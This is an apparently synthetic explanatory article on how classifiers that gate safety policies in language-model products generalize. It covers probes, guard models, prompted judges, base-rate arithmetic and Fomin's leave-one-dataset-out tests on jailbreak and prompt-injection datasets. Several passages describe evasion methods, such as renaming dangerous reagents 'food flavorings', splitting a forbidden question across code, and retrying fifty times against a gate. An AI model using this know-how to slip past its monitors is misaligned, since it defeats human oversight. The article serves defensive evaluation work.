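# Generalization limits of classifiers that decide when safety policies apply

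## What a gate decides and how its errors are counted

Companies that offer large language models to the public write safety policies for them, such as rules about helping with biological weapons or breaking into computers. They train the models to follow these rules, but the training works only in part, because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to do what its policy forbids. Several companies therefore run a gate beside the model. A gate is a learned classifier whose output decides whether a safety policy applies to a request, a conversation or a user. It learns its rule from examples labelled by people or other models instead of having an engineer write the rule out, so its record on those examples is only indirect evidence of how it will handle other kinds of requests. The quality of that evidence depends a great deal on which errors are counted and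 over what set of cases.

### One request through a gate

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to keep a virus culture alive. The gate receives the request in some form and computes a score, a single number that should be higher when the policy is more likely to cover the request. It compares the score with a threshold the operator set in advance. If the score is above the threshold, the gate fires, and the system refuses, answers under stricter rules, or passes the request to a different model. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

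*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for Google's language model. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest classifier in the paper's comparison multiplies the activations at one middle layer by learned weights, averages over all tokens, adds a constant and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The gate fires when σ(f(X) + b) > τ, where X is the activations, f is the weighted average, b is the constant, σ is the function that does the conversion and τ is the threshold. Training sets f and b but not τ. Kramár and colleagues chose τ afterwards, on separate data, by minimizing a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.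 Another team could use the same f and b, weight the errors differently and get a gate that behaves quite differently.

Products usually chain several classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers read the model's activations as it writes an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user, and a separate check either blocks the answer or lets it resume. In parallel, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity content and sends what it flags to a slower language model, which classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks high-risk ones. Chaining classifiers this way saves computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system whose lightweight early stage flags about 10% of traffic.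 That is far more than any company could refuse, but a false alarm at this stage only leads to some extra computation.

A gate can also classify the account instead of the message. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announces that the company's Astra model will have a stricter boundary for accounts the company assesses as higher risk. It also acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no evident link to cybersecurity.

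### What the four kinds can see

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe; Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family. Because it reads only text, one guard model can serve many different chatbots, but it adds a separate model call to every request, as *D²-Monitor* (2026) points out. The harmful content it misses depends on which text it gets. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who told a model to refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings". The answer alone looked like a harmless recipe, so a classifier also needed the prompt to recognize the danger.

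An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads the model's activations instead of its text. It reuses computation that the model performs anyway, and Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's. But each probe is specific to one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes such monitors as tied to the internal geometry of a specific checkpoint (one saved version of the model), and OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model it serves. Building a probe also requires access to the model's internals.

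Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model's activations hold no information about the request that the full text lacks, because they are a fixed function of the text the model has read. An ideal reader of the text could therefore detect intentions at least as well as a probe. A probe is convenient because the model has already processed the text, and a small classifier can pick out from the activations what it might never have learned from the words.

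A prompted judge is a general language model that is given a plain-language description of the policy and the request, and returns a verdict. It can apply broad knowledge to unfamiliar prompts, and its operator can change the policy by editing the description. It is also expensive; Kramár and colleagues note that a judge as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of serving. In their tests, the best arrangement used a probe to decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error than either classifier alone, though with wide error bars. Some systems fit more than one category. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a fine-tuned model that also reads a written policy for each request. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands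 of good labelled examples can still outperform it.

A router is a gate whose output selects which model or set of rules handles a request. It can use any of the classifiers above. When the selected model is less capable, the hand-over is called a fallback. Users can see a wrong refusal, but a wrong hand-over may look to them like an ordinary mediocre answer.

None of the four can detect a violation that only becomes apparent over more text than it judges at once. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, distinguishes classifiers that judge single tokens, whole prompts or responses, and entire sessions. A gate that scores one message at a time cannot detect a forbidden project that a user has spread over twenty innocent-looking questions.

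### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of cases covered by the policy that the gate flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases not covered by the policy that the gate flags. Neither means much without the other, since a gate that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Lowering the threshold raises both. Recall also depends on the test set. OpenAI reports recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, but its staff picked the test cases to be difficult, so these figures are not estimates for everyday traffic. A miss does not always cause harm, because the model may still refuse on its own. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) uses "leak" only for a request that the monitor misses and the model answers.

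Precision is the share of flags that are right. Unlike recall and the false positive rate, it depends on how common the covered requests are. With π for that base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

If a policy covers 100 of 1,000,000 requests, a gate with 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate correctly flags 95 of them and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the other 999,900. Fewer than one flag in fifty is correct. If the traffic then changes while the threshold stays the same, recall could drop to 70% and the false positive rate could rise to 2%.

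| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Covered requests flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Covered requests missed | 5 | 30 |
| Other requests flagged | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Precision | 1.9% | 0.35% |

Misses have gone up sixfold and false alarms fourfold. The operator can raise the threshold to bring the false alarms back down, but recall then falls below 70%.

Better recall would hardly help precision here, since only 2% of the gate's flags would be correct even if it caught all 100. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would raise precision to about 16%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against AI-driven scams, gives a milder example. It assumes 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and precision falls from 47.6% to 8.3% when attacks drop from one in a hundred interactions to one in a thousand. Cutting false positives tenfold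 restores precision to about its earlier level. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that predict harmful actions, discusses the neglect of this effect, usually called the base-rate fallacy.

A gate with low precision can still be acceptable. If a flag leads to a second check that takes half a second, 5,000 wrong flags in a million do little harm, but they do serious harm if each leads to a ban. Low precision does explain why developers set thresholds by how many false alarms they can tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the gate would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, and report that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. When covered requests are very rare, the flag rate nearly equals the false positive rate, so the operator can estimate that rate from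 live traffic without labelling anything. Estimating recall still requires labelled examples.

### Why a high AUC can mislead

Researchers often summarize a classifier by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen covered case scores higher than a randomly chosen uncovered one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

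AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.5% uses only the far left of the ROC plot, which makes up 0.5% of the total area. A classifier could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUC of 0.995.

Something close to this happens in practice. Gao tested probes on an AI agent in AgentDojo, a suite of tasks with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input data to take over its behavior. One probe had an AUC of 0.92. At the threshold Gao had fixed beforehand for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. The sample is small and falls short of the 40 cases Gao had set as the minimum for a firm conclusion, but zero out of 38 is hard to attribute to chance. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found a milder version of the problem in a fine-tuned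 safety classifier. Letting the classifier reason before its verdict improved overall accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1% its recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

### From one request to a session

People notice whether the gate interrupts their work session, rather than its false positive rate per request. If each request in a harmless session independently has a 0.5% chance of a false flag, a session of 50 requests has a 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%, chance of having none. Roughly 22% of such sessions therefore contain at least one false alarm. At the 5% rate that Gao uses for illustration, about 40% of harmless ten-request sessions would contain at least one.

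Independence is a poor assumption because the fifty requests come from one person, usually on one subject, and a gate that reads the conversation so far processes much of the same text each time. If a virologist's vocabulary triggers it once, it will probably trigger it again. Gao shows that without independence, the session rate can lie anywhere between the rate for a single request and that rate times the number of requests, here between 0.5% and 25%. The average number of false flags per session is 0.25 in every case, but they may fall occasionally on many users or repeatedly on a few, perhaps all biologists or security engineers. A test on single requests cannot distinguish these cases, however large it is.

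By the same arithmetic, an attacker who makes fifty independent attempts against a gate with 95% recall has a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

Counting by session also makes thresholds harder to justify. Suppose an operator wants to be 95% confident that at most a fraction α of harmless sessions will trigger an alarm, and sets the threshold at the highest score in a sample of m harmless sessions. The threshold is too low only if none of the m sessions falls in the highest-scoring fraction α, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that probability below 5% takes 59 independent sessions for α = 5%, as Gao calculates, and about 600 for α = 0.5%. That is not many for a large company, but the sample must come from the same distribution as the sessions the gate will later classify. When Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on one part of the AgentDojo data and applied them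 unchanged to the rest, two monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. Different kinds of shift need different remedies.

Sometimes new kinds of input arrive while the policy stays the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a classifier for abnormal lung scans whose training data predate COVID-19. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Even when users send the same prompts, an update to the underlying model can give a probe new input by changing the activations those prompts produce.

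A company may instead change its policy. If it decides, for example, to allow some vulnerability research that it used to refuse, the correct label for a given prompt flips even though the prompt is unchanged. Monitoring traffic will not reveal this. A guard model or a probe must be retrained on new labels, while a prompted judge needs a new paragraph in its prompt and the ability to apply it.

An attacker may also choose inputs because the gate gets them wrong. Cunningham and colleagues describe prompts that scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. The gate's average performance on unfamiliar prompts doesn't show how well it will resist such an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a comparison of 18 defences, found that their performance varied considerably with the style of jailbreak,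 so an attacker can try different styles to find one that works.

Real cases mix new inputs with new rules. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations with 9% false positives, but only 54% of AgentDojo's prompt injections with 10% false positives. The inputs were new, and the rule was partly new because the model's categories of harmful content only partly cover what an agent should not do. The false positive rate barely changed, so an operator who watched only for a rise in false alarms would not have noticed that the model was missing nearly half of the attacks.

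### What theory promises after a shift

The standard result on this subject comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their running example is a spam filter that has learned from some users' mail and now serves a new user. Let S be the old data, T the new data and h a classifier from some class H, for instance all linear probes on a given layer. Write ε for the error rate, the share of cases that h labels wrongly. Then

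ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

An ordinary test measures ε_S(h), the error on the old data. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the old data and some share of the new, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest gap between those shares across all pairs. If two probes disagree on 1% of old requests and 30% of new ones, ½ d(S, T) is at least 0.29. The term λ is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in H achieves.

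To prove the bound, let h* be that best classifier. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on the new data than on the old data, where they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

An operator can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the distance. With finite samples, the bound gains another term, which shrinks as the samples grow. A richer class H is more likely to contain a pair of classifiers that behave differently on the new data, so the bound is likely to be more informative for a linear probe than for a fine-tuned language model.

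A change in policy shows up in the term λ. If the company flips the correct label on 3% of requests and the traffic stays the same, every classifier is wrong about each of those requests under either the old policy or the new one, so λ is at least 0.03 even though the distance is zero. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that adaptation can fail even when two data sets look identical. Measuring λ requires labels for some of the new data, because λ includes the error on that data.

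The bound is also weak for gates because it concerns the overall error rate, and covered requests are rare. In the example of 100 covered requests in a million, a gate that never fires has an error rate of 0.01%, far better than the 0.5% of the gate that catches 95. A gate can therefore meet a guarantee that its error after a shift will stay below 1% and still have a recall of zero. A guarantee about recall would require applying the theory to covered requests alone, and the operator has the fewest examples of those.

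The bound still holds against an attacker, but it is nearly useless. It applies to any new distribution, including one that consists of a single jailbreak that the gate misses, repeated a million times. The gate's error on that distribution is 100%, so the bound must be at least 100% too. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary can repeat any one error, so no classifier that must answer every time can be guaranteed to have a low error rate.

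Goldwasser and colleagues obtain a guarantee by letting the classifier abstain and giving it the unlabelled test inputs before it classifies any of them. It can then abstain on a dense cluster of near-identical prompts, which is suspicious as a group even if each prompt looks normal alone. Their algorithm keeps errors low even against an attacker who knows everything about it, provided that the correct labels have not changed. However, there is no guarantee that it will rarely abstain on the attacker's inputs. If these have no overlap with the training data, the theory's only upper limit on the abstention rate is 100%. The algorithm also needs a batch of inputs, whereas a chatbot's gate has to rule on each request as it arrives. For such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a daily run over past material, but in a chatbot this would find a jailbreak only after the model had answered it.

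## Probes tested on datasets left out of training

Theory gives no useful limit on how much recall a gate loses when its inputs change, so researchers have to measure the loss. The usual test cannot measure it because the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Max Fomin of the security company Zenity left whole collections out of training and then tested activation probes on them. These probes are about as simple as a gate can be, which makes the effect of the choice of training data easier to see.

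### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin pooled 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections hidden in emails, tables and tool outputs, and attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. The harmless ones include office emails from the energy company Enron and ordinary questions and instructions. The probe only classifies each prompt as malicious or harmless.

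For each prompt, Fomin ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, and recorded its last-layer activations at the marker that ends the user's message, by which point the model had processed the whole prompt. These activations are 4,096 numbers. The probe is a logistic regression that uses one learned weight for each number to compute a score between 0 and 1. Unless stated otherwise, it flags a prompt when the score exceeds 0.5.

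In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the prompts into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Each dataset then supplies both training and test prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher trains on every dataset but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged one tiny dataset into a very similar larger one, which left 17 rounds. Researchers have long used this protocol to study classifiers that must handle new kinds of data. Fomin's contribution was to apply it to collections of attack prompts.

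The probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 on left-out datasets, which means the share of pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison with probes on Google's Gemma-3-27B and two small Qwen models from Alibaba. Across the four models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results were only slightly better on a larger model from the same family. The best raw-activation probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama classified 83.0% of left-out prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

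Fomin computed the AUC of 0.912 by pooling scores from all the left-out datasets, each scored by a different classifier. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even when both rank their own prompts well. However, some classifiers also ranked prompts poorly within a single dataset. Among the six datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

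### Some datasets lose far more than others

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on each dataset when it was trained with and without that dataset's training prompts. Leaving them out changed accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on SafeGuard, but lowered it from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav. Half of jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so random guessing would score 50%.

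These are the results for all 17 left-out datasets, with the probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy equals recall on datasets where every prompt is malicious, and 100% minus the false positive rate on datasets where none is.

| Left-out dataset | Main content | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | manipulated context | 30% | 96.7% |
| WildJailbreak | role-play jailbreaks | 91% | 78.6% |
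| Qualifire | jailbreaks, role-play | 40% | 77.8% |
| deepset | political bias, overridden instructions | 37% | 77.7% |
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks, hijacked instructions | 50% | 69.1% |
| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables | 95% | 63.1% |
| InjecAgent | injections in tool outputs | 100% | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 100% | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | password extraction | 100% | 79.4% |
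| LLMail | injections in emails | 100% | 71.4% |
| yanismiraoui | multilingual jailbreaks | 100% | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with context | 100% | 42.8% |
| Dolly | instructions | 0% | 99.6% |
| OpenOrca | instructions | 0% | 98.0% |
| SoftAge | prompt-writing examples | 0% | 95.1% |
| 10k Prompts | varied prompts | 0% | 92.4% |
| Enron | office emails | 0% | 82.6% |

The type of attack is a poor predictor of recall. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and each was in the training data when Fomin tested the other, yet recall was 90.8% on one and 42.8% on the other. The false positive rate also varies between datasets. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly's prompts and 17.4% of Enron's emails, so an operator who had checked the rate only on questions and instructions would have greatly underestimated it for emails.

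The results also depend on which model and layer supply the activations. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without training on any of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected 0%. Within Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1% at the last layer and 7.4% at layer 19, although average accuracy over all datasets fell only from 81.8% to 71.6%. For the other models, Fomin chose the layer that did best on the left-out datasets. Those results are slightly optimistic, because an operator would have to choose a layer before seeing the new data.

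### Does the probe recognize the source?

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so identifying which of these datasets a prompt came from is enough to label it. Based on the sizes and class shares that Fomin lists, a classifier that always gave the more common label in a prompt's source dataset would be right on about 90% of all prompts, which is better than the probe's 81.8% on left-out datasets. Recognizing sources can therefore raise a classifier's cross-validation score, but it doesn't help on a dataset left out of training.

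Fomin tested whether the activations reveal a prompt's source by training another logistic regression to name its dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time on the activations the probe uses and 96.6% of the time on features from a sparse autoencoder. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, each intended to represent one recognizable concept. The one Fomin used for Llama has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active on an average token.

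So a shortcut was available, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. This doesn't show that the probe used it. Office emails and jailbreaks differ in topic, length and format, and almost any description of a text that is good enough to detect attacks would also distinguish emails from jailbreaks.

To look for shortcuts in a classifier itself, Fomin trained one on the sparse features and checked how much each feature's weight depended on any single dataset. Let w be the feature's weight when the classifier trains on everything, and w₍₋ᵢ₎ its weight when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

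r = minᵢ (w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w).

Suppose a feature has weight 2.0 in the full classifier. When one dataset is left out of training, the weight is 1.9 without Enron, 0.4 without Mosscap, and between 1.8 and 2.2 for each of the others. The smallest ratio is 0.4 / 2.0, so the retention is 0.2, and most of the feature's weight depended on Mosscap. If the weight without Mosscap were −0.4, the retention would be −0.2, and the feature would count as a sign of attack in one classifier and a sign of harmlessness in the other.

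Fomin labels a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the most weight in each model, 14 are shortcuts in Llama (28%) and 22 in Gemma (44%). Some of Llama's 14, such as those that respond to Enron's email signatures, fire about equally often on malicious and harmless prompts. Others fire mostly on malicious prompts and look like real signs of an attack, but one of these kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out of training.

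The exact shares should be treated with caution because they change with the cutoff and the number of features examined. The Llama figure is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. With the cutoff kept at 0.5, it is 25% for the top 20 features and 43% for the top 200. The definition may also count valid features as shortcuts. Mosscap supplies nearly all of the password-extraction prompts, so a feature that correctly detects attempts to extract a password could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out. Fomin traces six of the shortcut features to Mosscap, more than to any other dataset, and some of them may be valid features that a probe can learn from only one dataset.

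Removing the 14 shortcut features barely changed the mean AUC on the left-out mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The result for deepset improved by 2.8 points, and the result for jayavibhav fell by 2.4. Fomin suggests that the probe then relies on other features that carry the same information, and that the gap persists because the datasets really do differ. The experiment shows that these 14 features are not solely responsible for the gap, but it does not rule out shortcuts in general, since more than 131,000 other features remained and many of them may identify the source just as well. The experiment also used a somewhat different classifier, a probe on sparse features, whose pooled AUC on left-out datasets was 0.838, compared with 0.912 for the probe on raw activations.

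Fomin also uses retention to explain individual flags. A feature's contribution to a score is its activation times its weight, and Fomin multiplies this by the feature's retention so that dataset-specific features rank lower. The adjustment changed the top 20 features for 98% of the prompts in a sample of 1,000, but nobody has yet tested whether the new explanations are more accurate.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

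Researchers have developed several ways to stop a classifier from relying on the source of its data. Fomin tried seven interventions, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | Average change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
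| Weight each prompt by 1 / dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 within datasets, −0.1 overall |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The averages hide large gains and losses on individual datasets. Training against a second classifier raised the score on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Deleting the 16 directions raised the score on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4.

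That deletion is the most informative of the seven. If the directions that identify the dataset had nothing to do with harm, removing them should have helped or done nothing. Instead, it made the probe measurably worse. Fomin also deleted 16 random directions, repeating this ten times, and the average change was −0.02 points. Some of what identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify an attack. The probe's weights support this too, since 9.2% of the length of its weight vector lies in the 16 directions that identify the dataset, compared with about 0.4% expected by chance.

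More training data of a similar kind may work better than any of these methods, but the evidence is mixed. In a harsher test, Fomin left out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests fell to 44.6% with both AdvBench and HarmBench missing, from 71.1% when only one was missing at a time. Accuracy on indirect injections barely changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%. Accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when BIPIA and InjecAgent were also missing, so training on related datasets can apparently reduce accuracy.

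### Against guard models and a prompted judge

Fomin compared the probe with three classifiers that read only text. Prompt Guard 2 is Meta's small guard model for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and Llama Guard 3 is its larger one for harmful content. The third was Llama-3.1-8B itself, prompted to answer "safe" or "unsafe". At its default threshold, the probe detected 68% of indirect injections (here meaning those in emails, code and tables), while Prompt Guard 2 detected 37.3%. But the probe also flagged 6.5% of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2. To make the comparison fairer, Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate matched each competitor's.

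| Classifier | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Injections in tool outputs | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | not tested | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 24.3% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | not tested | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 87.9% | 54.1% |
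| Prompted judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 21.5% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 94.5% | 63.4% |

In the paper's summary of contributions, Fomin claims that the probe beats Llama Guard 3, the judge and Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks at matched false positive rates. The results support this for the first two but not for Prompt Guard 2, which at 0.4% false positives did better than the probe on jailbreaks, indirect injections and password extraction. For a gate that refuses requests outright, the comparison with Prompt Guard 2 matters most, because operators of such gates cannot tolerate a false positive rate of 3%.

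Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 have no scores for injections in tool outputs because, according to Fomin, neither can process the tool descriptions in those prompts. This limit comes more from the test format than from Prompt Guard 2. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave fifteen released detectors only the text returned by a tool. At a 1% false positive rate, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of injections in AgentDojo and 57.9% in τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. Liu built the τ-bench injections from InjecAgent's attack texts.

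The judge's score depended heavily on how Fomin worded its instructions. On a smaller set of about 10,000 prompts, the judge detected 11.0% of indirect injections with 1.4% false positives when given plain instructions. Mentioning indirect injection by name raised detection to 23.5%, with 0.5% false positives, and a version with three worked examples reached 46.0%, with 3.5% false positives. Telling the judge that it was a security analyst raised detection to 93.0%, but false positives rose to 18.9%, and this version flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. The probe detected 68.2% with 3.4% false positives, more than the judge detected under any wording with an acceptable false positive rate. Fomin also tried letting the judge reason first, but it ran out of space before giving a verdict.

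Four prompt wordings on one small model from 2024 are a limited test of prompted judges. Liu used a compressed copy of the same Llama model, told it what the user had asked for, and asked whether the tool's output was meant to make the assistant do something else. This judge caught 55.3% of injections in AgentDojo and 78.3% in τ-bench at a 1% false positive rate. The test prompts differ from Fomin's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the user's request clearly gives a judge useful information that Fomin's judge lacked.

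### The best threshold moves too

Fomin matched the false positive rates using the probe's scores on the left-out harmless datasets themselves. An operator has to set the threshold before new traffic arrives, and the study gives little reason to expect that an old threshold will suit new data. The threshold with the highest F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset and 0.73 for jayavibhav. Using 0.5 instead lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on deepset, but by less than one on jayavibhav.

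BIPIA somewhat exaggerates the spread in best thresholds. Since 95% of its prompts are malicious, a classifier that flags everything has an F1 of about 0.98, and a threshold near zero comes close to flagging everything. This does not explain the result for deepset, where only 37% of the prompts are malicious and the best threshold was just as low. Across all left-out prompts, F1 was 0.848 at a threshold of 0.01 and 0.793 at 0.5. *Gate AI* (2026), a later evaluation of a commercial-style detector on 16 benchmarks, includes leave-one-dataset-out tests. It applies one threshold to every benchmark, which is closer to what an operator has to do.

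### Whether the datasets exaggerate the loss

The gap remains without the single-class datasets, where recognizing a prompt's source is especially useful for predicting its label. Fomin repeated the comparison on mixed datasets only. With BIPIA excluded as nearly single-class, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on left-out datasets than in cross-validation, with a range from 3.4 to 22.2 points. With BIPIA included, the gap was 41.1 points. The easy harmless datasets make the overall gap look smaller, because the probe does well on them under either protocol. Duplicates probably also make it look smaller, since about 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have an exact copy in another dataset, so the classifier had already seen some of its test prompts in training.

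The quality of the labels is a more serious worry. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a review by another security company that has its own detector, advises against using Mosscap as a benchmark because the attackers had one narrow objective and the prompts lack structure and often repeat. It also describes Mosscap as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin counts them all as malicious, so some of the probe's misses there may have been correct. If so, it is odd that Prompt Guard 2 had 100% recall on the same prompts, because it must have flagged the harmless ones too. It may have been reacting to the system prompt that Fomin put before every Mosscap prompt, which told the model to guard a secret password.

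HiddenLayer also urges caution with jayavibhav, where the attacks use a limited range of techniques, and with deepset, which consists largely of attempts to provoke politically biased answers. But it recommends Qualifire, where it found few labelling errors. When Qualifire was left out of training, the probe's accuracy on it was 77.8%, while a classifier that called every prompt harmless would have scored 60%. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of the probe's mistakes on this dataset.

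Some datasets also differ in what they count as malicious. BIPIA includes hidden instructions that ask for something innocent, such as recommending a book. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, left these out of a test of guard models because a guard model is "arguably right to score low" on them. A probe trained on bomb-making requests and stolen passwords is likewise unlikely to flag a book recommendation. In the bound from Ben-David and colleagues, part of the loss on BIPIA therefore belongs to λ, the term for conflicting labels, rather than to the distance between old and new inputs. The gap of 8.4 points may be too pessimistic for a company that applies one fixed policy to new kinds of prompts, but it is a closer match if the policy changes as well.

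In another respect, the test is too easy, because all its attacks come from fixed collections. No attacker adjusted them to get past the probe, as attackers do against gates in public use.

Liu provides the strongest support for Fomin's general finding. Liu tested finished products instead of training new classifiers, and the products' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were practically unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01. PIGuard, a guard model for prompt injection, had the best result on BIPIA, catching 95.1% of injections at 1% false positives, but it caught only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, although not the particular attacks Liu used for testing.

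PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack texts, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it had not. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was new. The best detector on both agent benchmarks came from Horizon-Labs. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data, but the data did include injections planted in documents and tool outputs. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were only nine unseen attacks and Liu could inspect the training data of only two detectors. It is consistent with Fomin's results, where two datasets of harmful requests could differ by 48 points.

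Detectors' false positive rates carried over between datasets much better than their detection rates did. The detectors that wrongly flagged many tool outputs in AgentDojo mostly did so in τ-bench too, with a rank correlation of 0.67. But false positive rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to the rates on tool outputs. One guard model from the company ProtectAI flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. An operator would therefore need to measure the rate on the kind of text the gate will process.

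## Detectors that respond to wording instead of harm

Fomin's tests on eighteen datasets left open what a probe responds to. In *False Sense of Security* (2025; published in Findings of ACL 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues investigated this by editing prompts to change the meaning but keep the phrasing, or the reverse. They conclude that probes mostly learn instruction-like phrasing and trigger words, which are words common in malicious prompts.

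### What near-perfect accuracy is worth

Each training set had at most 500 prompts from one harmless dataset and 500 from one malicious dataset. Wang and colleagues took the last-layer activations at the final token of each prompt and used them to train a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. They did this for seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

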